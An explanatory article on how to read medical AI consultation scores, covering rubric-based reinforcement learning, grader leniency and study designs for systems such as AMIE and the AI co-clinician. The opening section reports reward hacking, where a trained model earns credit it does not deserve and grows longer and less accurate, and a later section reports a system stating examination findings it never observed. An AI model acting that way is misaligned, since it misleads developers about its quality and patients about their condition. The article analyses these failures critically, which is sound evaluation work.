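Gaps in a rubric matter more once developers use it for training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to the same question, a grader scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. If a safe reply and a dangerous one get the same score, training does not favor the safe one.

*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) addresses the cost of writing a new rubric for every training question. The team at Optum AI grouped similar HealthBench criteria for tasks involving health data and condensed them into 29 reusable ones, such as not inventing facts. For each question, a model selects the relevant criteria. A reply earns +1 for each desirable criterion it meets, −1 for each undesirable one and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average.

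Yang and colleagues report that models trained this way were competitive with models trained on criteria people had written for each question. They judged the models by human-written rubrics from HealthBench and another benchmark, not by their own 29 criteria, which avoids the most obvious circularity. But those rubrics can have gaps too, so a model could score higher without making fewer factual errors. The reward is also additive, so a reply that meets nine desirable criteria and one undesirable one gets (9 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.8, even if the undesirable one is a dangerous fabrication.

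In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found evidence that such training can make replies worse. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions with rubrics and compared two graders.

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the model increasingly earned credit it did not deserve. A panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. The grader often accepted half of a two-part requirement, or counted something as stated when the reply only implied it. With GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate grader, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

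The better grader did not solve the problem, because the rubrics themselves rewarded the wrong things. When the panel judged replies by the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. When it judged them without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Its average ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, were:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
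| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that checked whether a reply contained something, and only 8.6% to criteria that checked whether it was correct or avoided a fault. The trained model's replies became almost three times as long. Mahmoud and colleagues found more false claims in replies that met more of the "contains something" criteria, but the share of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many of those criteria a reply met. The model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it said more.

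No clinician rated these replies, and the panel was told to pay special attention to false claims, which counts against a long reply. Each setting also had only one training run. The trade-off was smaller on HealthBench questions, where completeness rose by 0.84 and factual correctness fell by 0.42. The difference more likely comes from the questions. Mahmoud and colleagues relate the smaller effects to HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics, but these can't explain the ratings, because the model did not train on them and the panel rated the replies without them.

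*ConRub-Med* (2026) combines criteria from several models so that training depends less on any one of them, but this won't help with a danger they all overlook. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for high marks on a criterion whose required content is missing from the reply. It adds an explicit check that the information or action is there, and reports consistent gains over training with fixed rubrics. Such a check would stop a model from earning credit for an ambulance it never mentioned, but it would not penalise the double dose of diabetes medicine. Before training, a developer could plant errors like that one, see which dangerous ones leave the reward unchanged, and add criteria for them.

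## Reading a published consultation score

Most readers see a consultation score in an abstract or a news story, without the rubric behind it. To judge the score, they need to know who the patients were, what counted as correct, who graded and what the graders knew, which doctors served as the comparison, how the evaluators counted critical errors, and whether the total hides a low score on any part. Papers usually answer most of these questions, though often far from the abstract.

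### Who were the patients?

Most consultation scores come from invented patients, but AMIE has also talked to real ones. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with it by text before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it for any of four reasons, including potential harm to the patient, but no physician had to.

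That result depends heavily on who took part. Clinic staff had already decided that none of these patients needed emergency care. The study also excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancies. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer and tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent care patients. The man with diabetes needed emergency care and would have been excluded, so the absence of safety stops is little evidence of how AMIE would have advised him. Even for patients like those in the study, no stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%.

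The threshold for a safety stop is also high. Supervisors spoke up about three chats without stopping them. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected a date. The first two chats might have lost marks under a rubric with items for warning signs.

A study can include many consultations but little variety among its patients. In *Quality, Safety, and Disparities of AI Chatbots in Managing Chronic Diseases*, Si, Meng and colleagues (2025) ran 384 consultations with ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, using only two cases, unstable angina and asthma. They varied six details, such as the patient's age and wealth, to create 64 profiles for each disease, and ran each profile three times.

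Varying patients' wealth while keeping their symptoms the same is a good way to detect unequal treatment. The bot prescribed an average of 4.45 drugs to wealthier patients and 3.73 to poorer ones. But the 384 runs covered only two cases, so they cannot show how well the bot would diagnose a third disease.

### What counted as correct?

*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI system called Doctronic with the clinicians who handled the same 500 online urgent care visits. The system's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of visits. This figure measures concordance, or how often the two agreed, rather than accuracy, because they could both be wrong.

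Suppose the clinicians were right in 85% of visits. With 81% agreement, the system's accuracy could lie anywhere between these limits:

- **Lowest:** the system agrees with every one of the clinicians' mistakes and is wrong whenever they disagree. Its accuracy is 81 − 15 = 66%.
- **Highest:** both are right whenever they agree, and the system is also right in every visit that the clinicians got wrong. Its accuracy is 81 + 15 = 96%.

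The clinicians' conclusions were not independent of the AI's either. Doctronic's *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians* reports that the clinicians had access to the AI's notes, although they were free to reach their own conclusions. If the notes on the man with diabetes had suggested indigestion and a busy clinician had accepted that, the visit would have counted as a match.

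Experts reviewed the visits in which the diagnoses differed. They judged the AI better in 36.1%, the clinician better in 9.3%, and the two equivalent in the rest. These percentages are consistent with 97 visits, with the AI better in 35 and the clinician better in 9. That is a good result for the AI, but because the experts reviewed only disagreements, they couldn't find mistakes that the AI and the clinician both made in the other 403 visits.

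Hayat and colleagues also report that treatment plans aligned in 99.2% of visits. The plans must therefore have aligned in nearly all of the 97 visits where the diagnoses differed. This may be reasonable, since many minor infections call for the same advice. It could also mean that the standard for a match was loose.

Judging the AI's and the physicians' advice separately gives a more useful comparison. Medical Economics' *Are you smarter than an AI algorithm?* (2025) describes another study of virtual urgent care, in which the AI gave optimal recommendations in 77% of cases and the physicians in 67%.

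For AMIE's real patients, Brodeur and colleagues took the final diagnosis from medical records eight weeks after the appointment. AMIE's list of up to seven conditions included that diagnosis, or something very close, for 88 of 98 patients (90%). The match was among the first three conditions for 73 patients (75%) and came first for 55 (56%). Headlines will usually give the 90% figure, though all three are correct.

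Waiting eight weeks allows test results and specialists' opinions to correct a first impression. However, no test had confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, and the reference diagnosis was often just the judgment of the doctor at the appointment. The researchers had sent that doctor AMIE's transcript, including its list of diagnoses. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for these 52 patients than for the 46 with a confirmed diagnosis, perhaps because the 52 had simpler illnesses or because AMIE influenced the reference diagnosis. The result for the 46 is therefore safer to rely on. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) reports that accuracy remained high in that group.

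### Who graded, and what did they know?

Google's AI co-clinician talks to patients by live video. Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*, tested it on 20 scenarios against three primary care physicians, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, and a version of the co-clinician without its planning component. Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) played the patients in 120 consultations, 30 for each of the four groups.

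The resident who played the patient also graded the consultation immediately afterwards. Residents did not know which AI system they were talking to, but they knew when they were talking to a physician. A resident who expected physicians to do better could have graded them more generously, perhaps without noticing. This bias is less likely to affect the comparison between the AI systems.

A second resident repeated ten of the scenarios, which gives some idea of how stable the grades were. The two residents' rankings by total score on the case-specific rubrics had a Kendall's tau of 0.92. For triage, tau was 0.55, the lowest of the rubrics' seven parts. The AI equalled the physicians on triage, with 92% each, so the most encouraging result comes from the least stable part. High marks leave little difference to rank, which may explain some of the instability. On a general rating of how well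 the doctor dealt with the patient's concerns, tau was −0.06, so the residents' rankings were essentially unrelated.

Brodeur and colleagues did more to hide who had produced each answer. They cut AMIE's and the physicians' lists of diagnoses to the same length and put their management plans into the same format. Three physicians then rated each patient's lists and plans. When asked to guess the source, evaluators were right 59% of the time, so the blinding worked fairly well.

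AMIE's and the physicians' diagnoses did not differ significantly in quality, and their plans did not differ significantly in safety or appropriateness. The physicians' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. But the physicians had met the patients and could use their medical records, and many had read AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. The comparison therefore doesn't show which reasons better from the same information.

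When the grader is a language model, readers should check whether it is related to the system under test. In the supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Gemini 1.5 Pro compared reference care plans with plans by a version of AMIE, which is also built on Gemini. It picked AMIE's plans 75% to 95% of the time on average. The researchers acknowledge that such graders favour machine-written text, and they used these results to choose between designs, not to claim that AMIE's plans were better than the reference.

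### Which doctors did the system beat?

*Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, whose corresponding author is Jakob Kather, describes AIDOC, an agent that interviews a simulated patient, orders tests and prescribes drugs inside a copy of a hospital record system. The first version of the paper said that AIDOC significantly outperformed six human physicians. The published referee reports show how experts question such a claim.

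The referees objected that four of the six physicians were residents and that none was a board-certified emergency physician, although the cases were emergencies. One referee asked the authors to claim only that AIDOC had beaten six physicians in a simulation. The authors toned down their claims and recruited four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years of experience. AIDOC outperformed them too, which makes the result much stronger.

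Another objection concerned the comparison on continuing the drugs that patients already took at home, where AIDOC matched 94.6% of the hospital's prescriptions and the physicians matched 5.1%. AIDOC was instructed to list every drug. The physicians could write "continue home meds", as doctors often do, but they got no credit for it. After the authors gave credit for the phrase, the board-certified physicians differed from the hospital's record in only 11.5% of decisions. Most of the original gap apparently came from how the physicians had written their answers.

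A referee then asked what the remaining 11.5% meant. If several treatments were acceptable, marking the physicians against what one hospital had done would penalise them for sensible choices. The authors added a discussion of this, which the referee accepted.

The referees raised several other problems that readers can look for in any study:

| Objection | What the authors did |
|---|---|
| The graders and AIDOC both used GPT-4o, so the graders might favour AIDOC's style | Had a board-certified physician check each type of model grading; they report very high agreement and no bias towards either side |
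| AIDOC ordered 51.1% of the available blood tests, compared with 34.6% for the physicians, and might be wasteful | Showed that the extra orders were blood tests, not scans, and discussed the cost |
| Every patient needed admission to hospital | Added 80 cases to test decisions between admission and discharge |
| The simulated patient was a "perfect historian", because its answers came from a tidy summary written after the hospital stay | Audited the simulator's answers and tried to trick it into revealing the diagnosis |
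| GPT-4o may have seen the public hospital records during training | Acknowledged the possibility |

The authors also renamed the system MIRA because a company already used the name Aidoc. By the last round, the referees had no further requests, but one still considered the reliance on old records from a single hospital an inherent limitation. Real patients forget symptoms and tell their stories in the wrong order. Audits can show that a simulated patient answers consistently, but they can't make it behave this way.

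### How did the evaluators count critical errors?

The rubrics for the AI co-clinician included "non-negotiable" items, such as recognising an emergency, but graders scored each item from 0 to 2 and added up the points. In the depression scenario, the system lost some points because it did not screen properly for self-harm, but its score was not capped.

On warning signs overall, the physicians earned 87% of the points, the co-clinician 67% and GPT-Realtime 20%. Because these are shares of points, a reader can't work out how many of the 30 consultations in each group contained a potentially fatal error. The gap of 20 percentage points between the physicians and the co-clinician is still the most worrying result in the study, because warning signs often determine whether a patient needs urgent care.

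Shah and colleagues also found that the system sometimes reported examination findings it had never observed, apparently because they fitted the likely diagnosis. In the pancreatitis scenario, it inferred a sign of abdominal inflammation without checking for it. A grader using an ordinary rubric criterion such as "identifies abdominal tenderness" would give credit for this invented finding unless they also checked the video.

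But a system can lose points without endangering the patient. In the unstable angina scenario, the system tended to end the conversation early and insist that the patient go to an emergency room, much as the system in Consultation B did. The researchers fault it for not naming the next tests, such as a heart tracing. For a patient at home, though, being told to go to the emergency room matters far more than knowing which tests come next.

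Readers should also check that an error rate comes from the same test as the headline score. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* reports one critical error in 98 cases. That figure comes from a separate test in which the co-clinician answered written questions from primary care, so it doesn't measure errors in the video consultations. With only 98 cases, the true rate could be as high as about 5.6%.

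A very high pass rate may only mean that the safety test was easy. In *Doctorina MedBench* (2026), a system called AI Doctor passed the check on critical conditions in 99.6% of 254 invented cases. GPT-5, with only a basic prompt, passed in 98.8%, although it usually answered straight after the patient's opening words and averaged 0.66 exchanges per case, compared with nearly 12 for AI Doctor. Passing this check is therefore weak evidence that a system asks the right questions.

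### Does the total hide a weak part?

According to The Decoder, the AI co-clinician matched or beat primary care physicians in 68 of 140 areas. Each area is one of the rubric's seven parts, scored in one of 20 scenarios. The AI was ahead in 19 areas, the two sides were level in 49, and the physicians were ahead in 72, so the physicians matched or beat the AI in 121. Each comparison rests on only one or two consultations per side, and the count gives communication the same weight as warning signs.

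Shah and colleagues call the AI "statistically non-inferior" to the physicians in communication and counselling, where it scored 75% and they scored 92%. With only 30 consultations in each group, a 17-point gap may not be statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the AI and the physicians performed equally well.

The ERNIE Bot study shows how much a diagnosis score can leave out. Si and colleagues later ran 40 consultations each with ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and primary care providers in the Chinese city of Luohe, using the same two diseases:

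| | Correct diagnosis | Any unnecessary test | Any unsuitable drug | Essential checklist items completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE Bot 3.5 | 77.3% | 91.9% | 57.8% | 20.3% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 92.5% | 92.5% | 67.5% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 100% | 60.0% | 64.6% |
| Primary care providers | 25.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% | 37.1% |

The first column alone gives a misleading comparison of the chatbots with the local providers. The chatbots were better at diagnosis, but more than half of their consultations included an unsuitable or potentially harmful drug. ERNIE Bot's 77.3% includes every consultation in which any diagnosis it offered was correct. Its first diagnosis was correct in 55.5% of consultations.

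The columns on tests and drugs also need careful reading, because they count consultations with at least one mistake. ChatGPT-4o prescribed an average of 5.5 drugs and the providers 0.65, so ChatGPT-4o had many more chances to make a mistake. Si and colleagues found that the share of all tests and drugs that were unnecessary was similar for chatbots and providers. The chatbots seem to have ordered more of everything rather than chosen less carefully. Still, a patient who takes five drugs is more exposed to harm than one who takes none. All three chatbots are now old, but readers still need to look beyond the first column when they read scores for newer ones.

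*Doctorina MedBench* shows the same problem in a newer system. AI Doctor got the diagnosis right in 91% of cases but scored only 47% for its differential diagnoses and 54% for treatment.

A low total can be just as misleading. In TeleMedBench's November 2026 comparison of 12 model families on 579 public cases, the best overall pass rate was 23.4% with images and 22.4% with text alone. A consultation had to pass separately on clinical decisions, consultation quality and tool use, so these rates don't show that the best model gave bad medical advice to three patients in four. A system that passed each part 62% of the time, independently, would pass all three only 24% of the time.

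The tool-use part covers, for example, whether the model recorded a referral it had promised and whether its notes followed the required structure. An unrecorded referral can harm a patient, while a badly formatted note may only annoy a colleague. Claude Opus 5, Qwen3.8-Max and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash were among the leaders on clinical decisions, but Zhu and colleagues found that poor tool use lowered their overall results. Someone choosing a model to advise patients, with staff handling the records, should look at the separate pass rates.

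The separate results also show a possible trade-off that a single total would hide. Models that asked more questions and gave longer replies tended to make better clinical decisions, but more of their consultations contained misleading or potentially harmful statements. Zhu and colleagues do not conclude that asking questions causes errors, since longer replies also contain more claims.

### A worked reading: 83% against 68%

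In August 2026, Google reported that AMIE scored 83% in video consultations, while primary care physicians scored 68%. This is among the best results so far for an AI system in a full consultation, and the study is better designed than most.

The patients were professional actors, and Nagda and colleagues had trouble recruiting older ones. The result therefore doesn't cover skin disease or frail patients with several illnesses at once, although the 100 scenarios include a broad range of complaints.

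An OSCE laboratory prepared the reference diagnoses and the 20-point rubrics, and primary care physicians verified them. AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the physicians it was tested against. The correct diagnosis was among AMIE's first three in 98% of cases and among the physicians' first three in 90%, a difference that was not statistically significant. AMIE and the physicians gave these diagnoses in a questionnaire after the consultation. AMIE had more time for this step than during the conversation, and it combined several drafts into one answer. The 91% therefore measures the whole system, including work it did after the consultation.

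The graders were 20 primary care physicians who took no part in the consultations, which is a clear improvement on the co-clinician study. They saw the recordings in random order, but could recognise AMIE by its synthetic voice. The ten physicians in the comparison were board-certified and had practised for an average of 4.5 years after training. They had to keep their cameras off because AMIE has no face. This probably hurt their rapport with patients more than their diagnoses.

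To see whether one part accounts for the lead, we can apply the point values from the gastritis rubric to the average scores for each part:

| Part | Points | AMIE | Physicians | Contribution to AMIE's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History taking | 6 | 86% | 78% | 2.4 |
| Observation and examination | 4 | 74% | 47% | 5.4 |
| Reasoning | 4 | 90% | 76% | 2.8 |
| Treatment | 4 | 79% | 67% | 2.4 |
| Communication | 2 | 85% | 68% | 1.7 |
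| **Total** | **20** | **82.9%** | **68.2%** | **14.7** |

These totals match the published ones after rounding, so the other rubrics probably divide their points in a similar way. More than a third of AMIE's lead comes from observation and examination. Physicians often relied on questions, while AMIE systematically guided patients through movements and checks. It's uncertain whether all those checks were worthwhile, because a text-only version of AMIE, which could not see the patient, diagnosed about as accurately. Even without the examination points, AMIE would still lead by about 85% to 74%.

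The main results don't include a rate of critical errors. Graders noted some cases in which AMIE did not advise patients about warning signs, but the average score of 83% doesn't show how many of those omissions were dangerous. We also can't compare the 83% with scores from other studies. Physicians scored 85% on the rubrics in the co-clinician study and 68% here, and that gap is much more likely to come from differences in the cases, rubrics and graders than from a decline in physicians' skill within a few months.

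The score supports the claim that, in video consultations with actors, AMIE did more of what primary care physicians look for than ten other primary care physicians did. It does not show that AMIE makes fewer dangerous mistakes than those physicians, or that real patients would be healthier after talking to it. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes a planned trial that would test conversational AI in real care.
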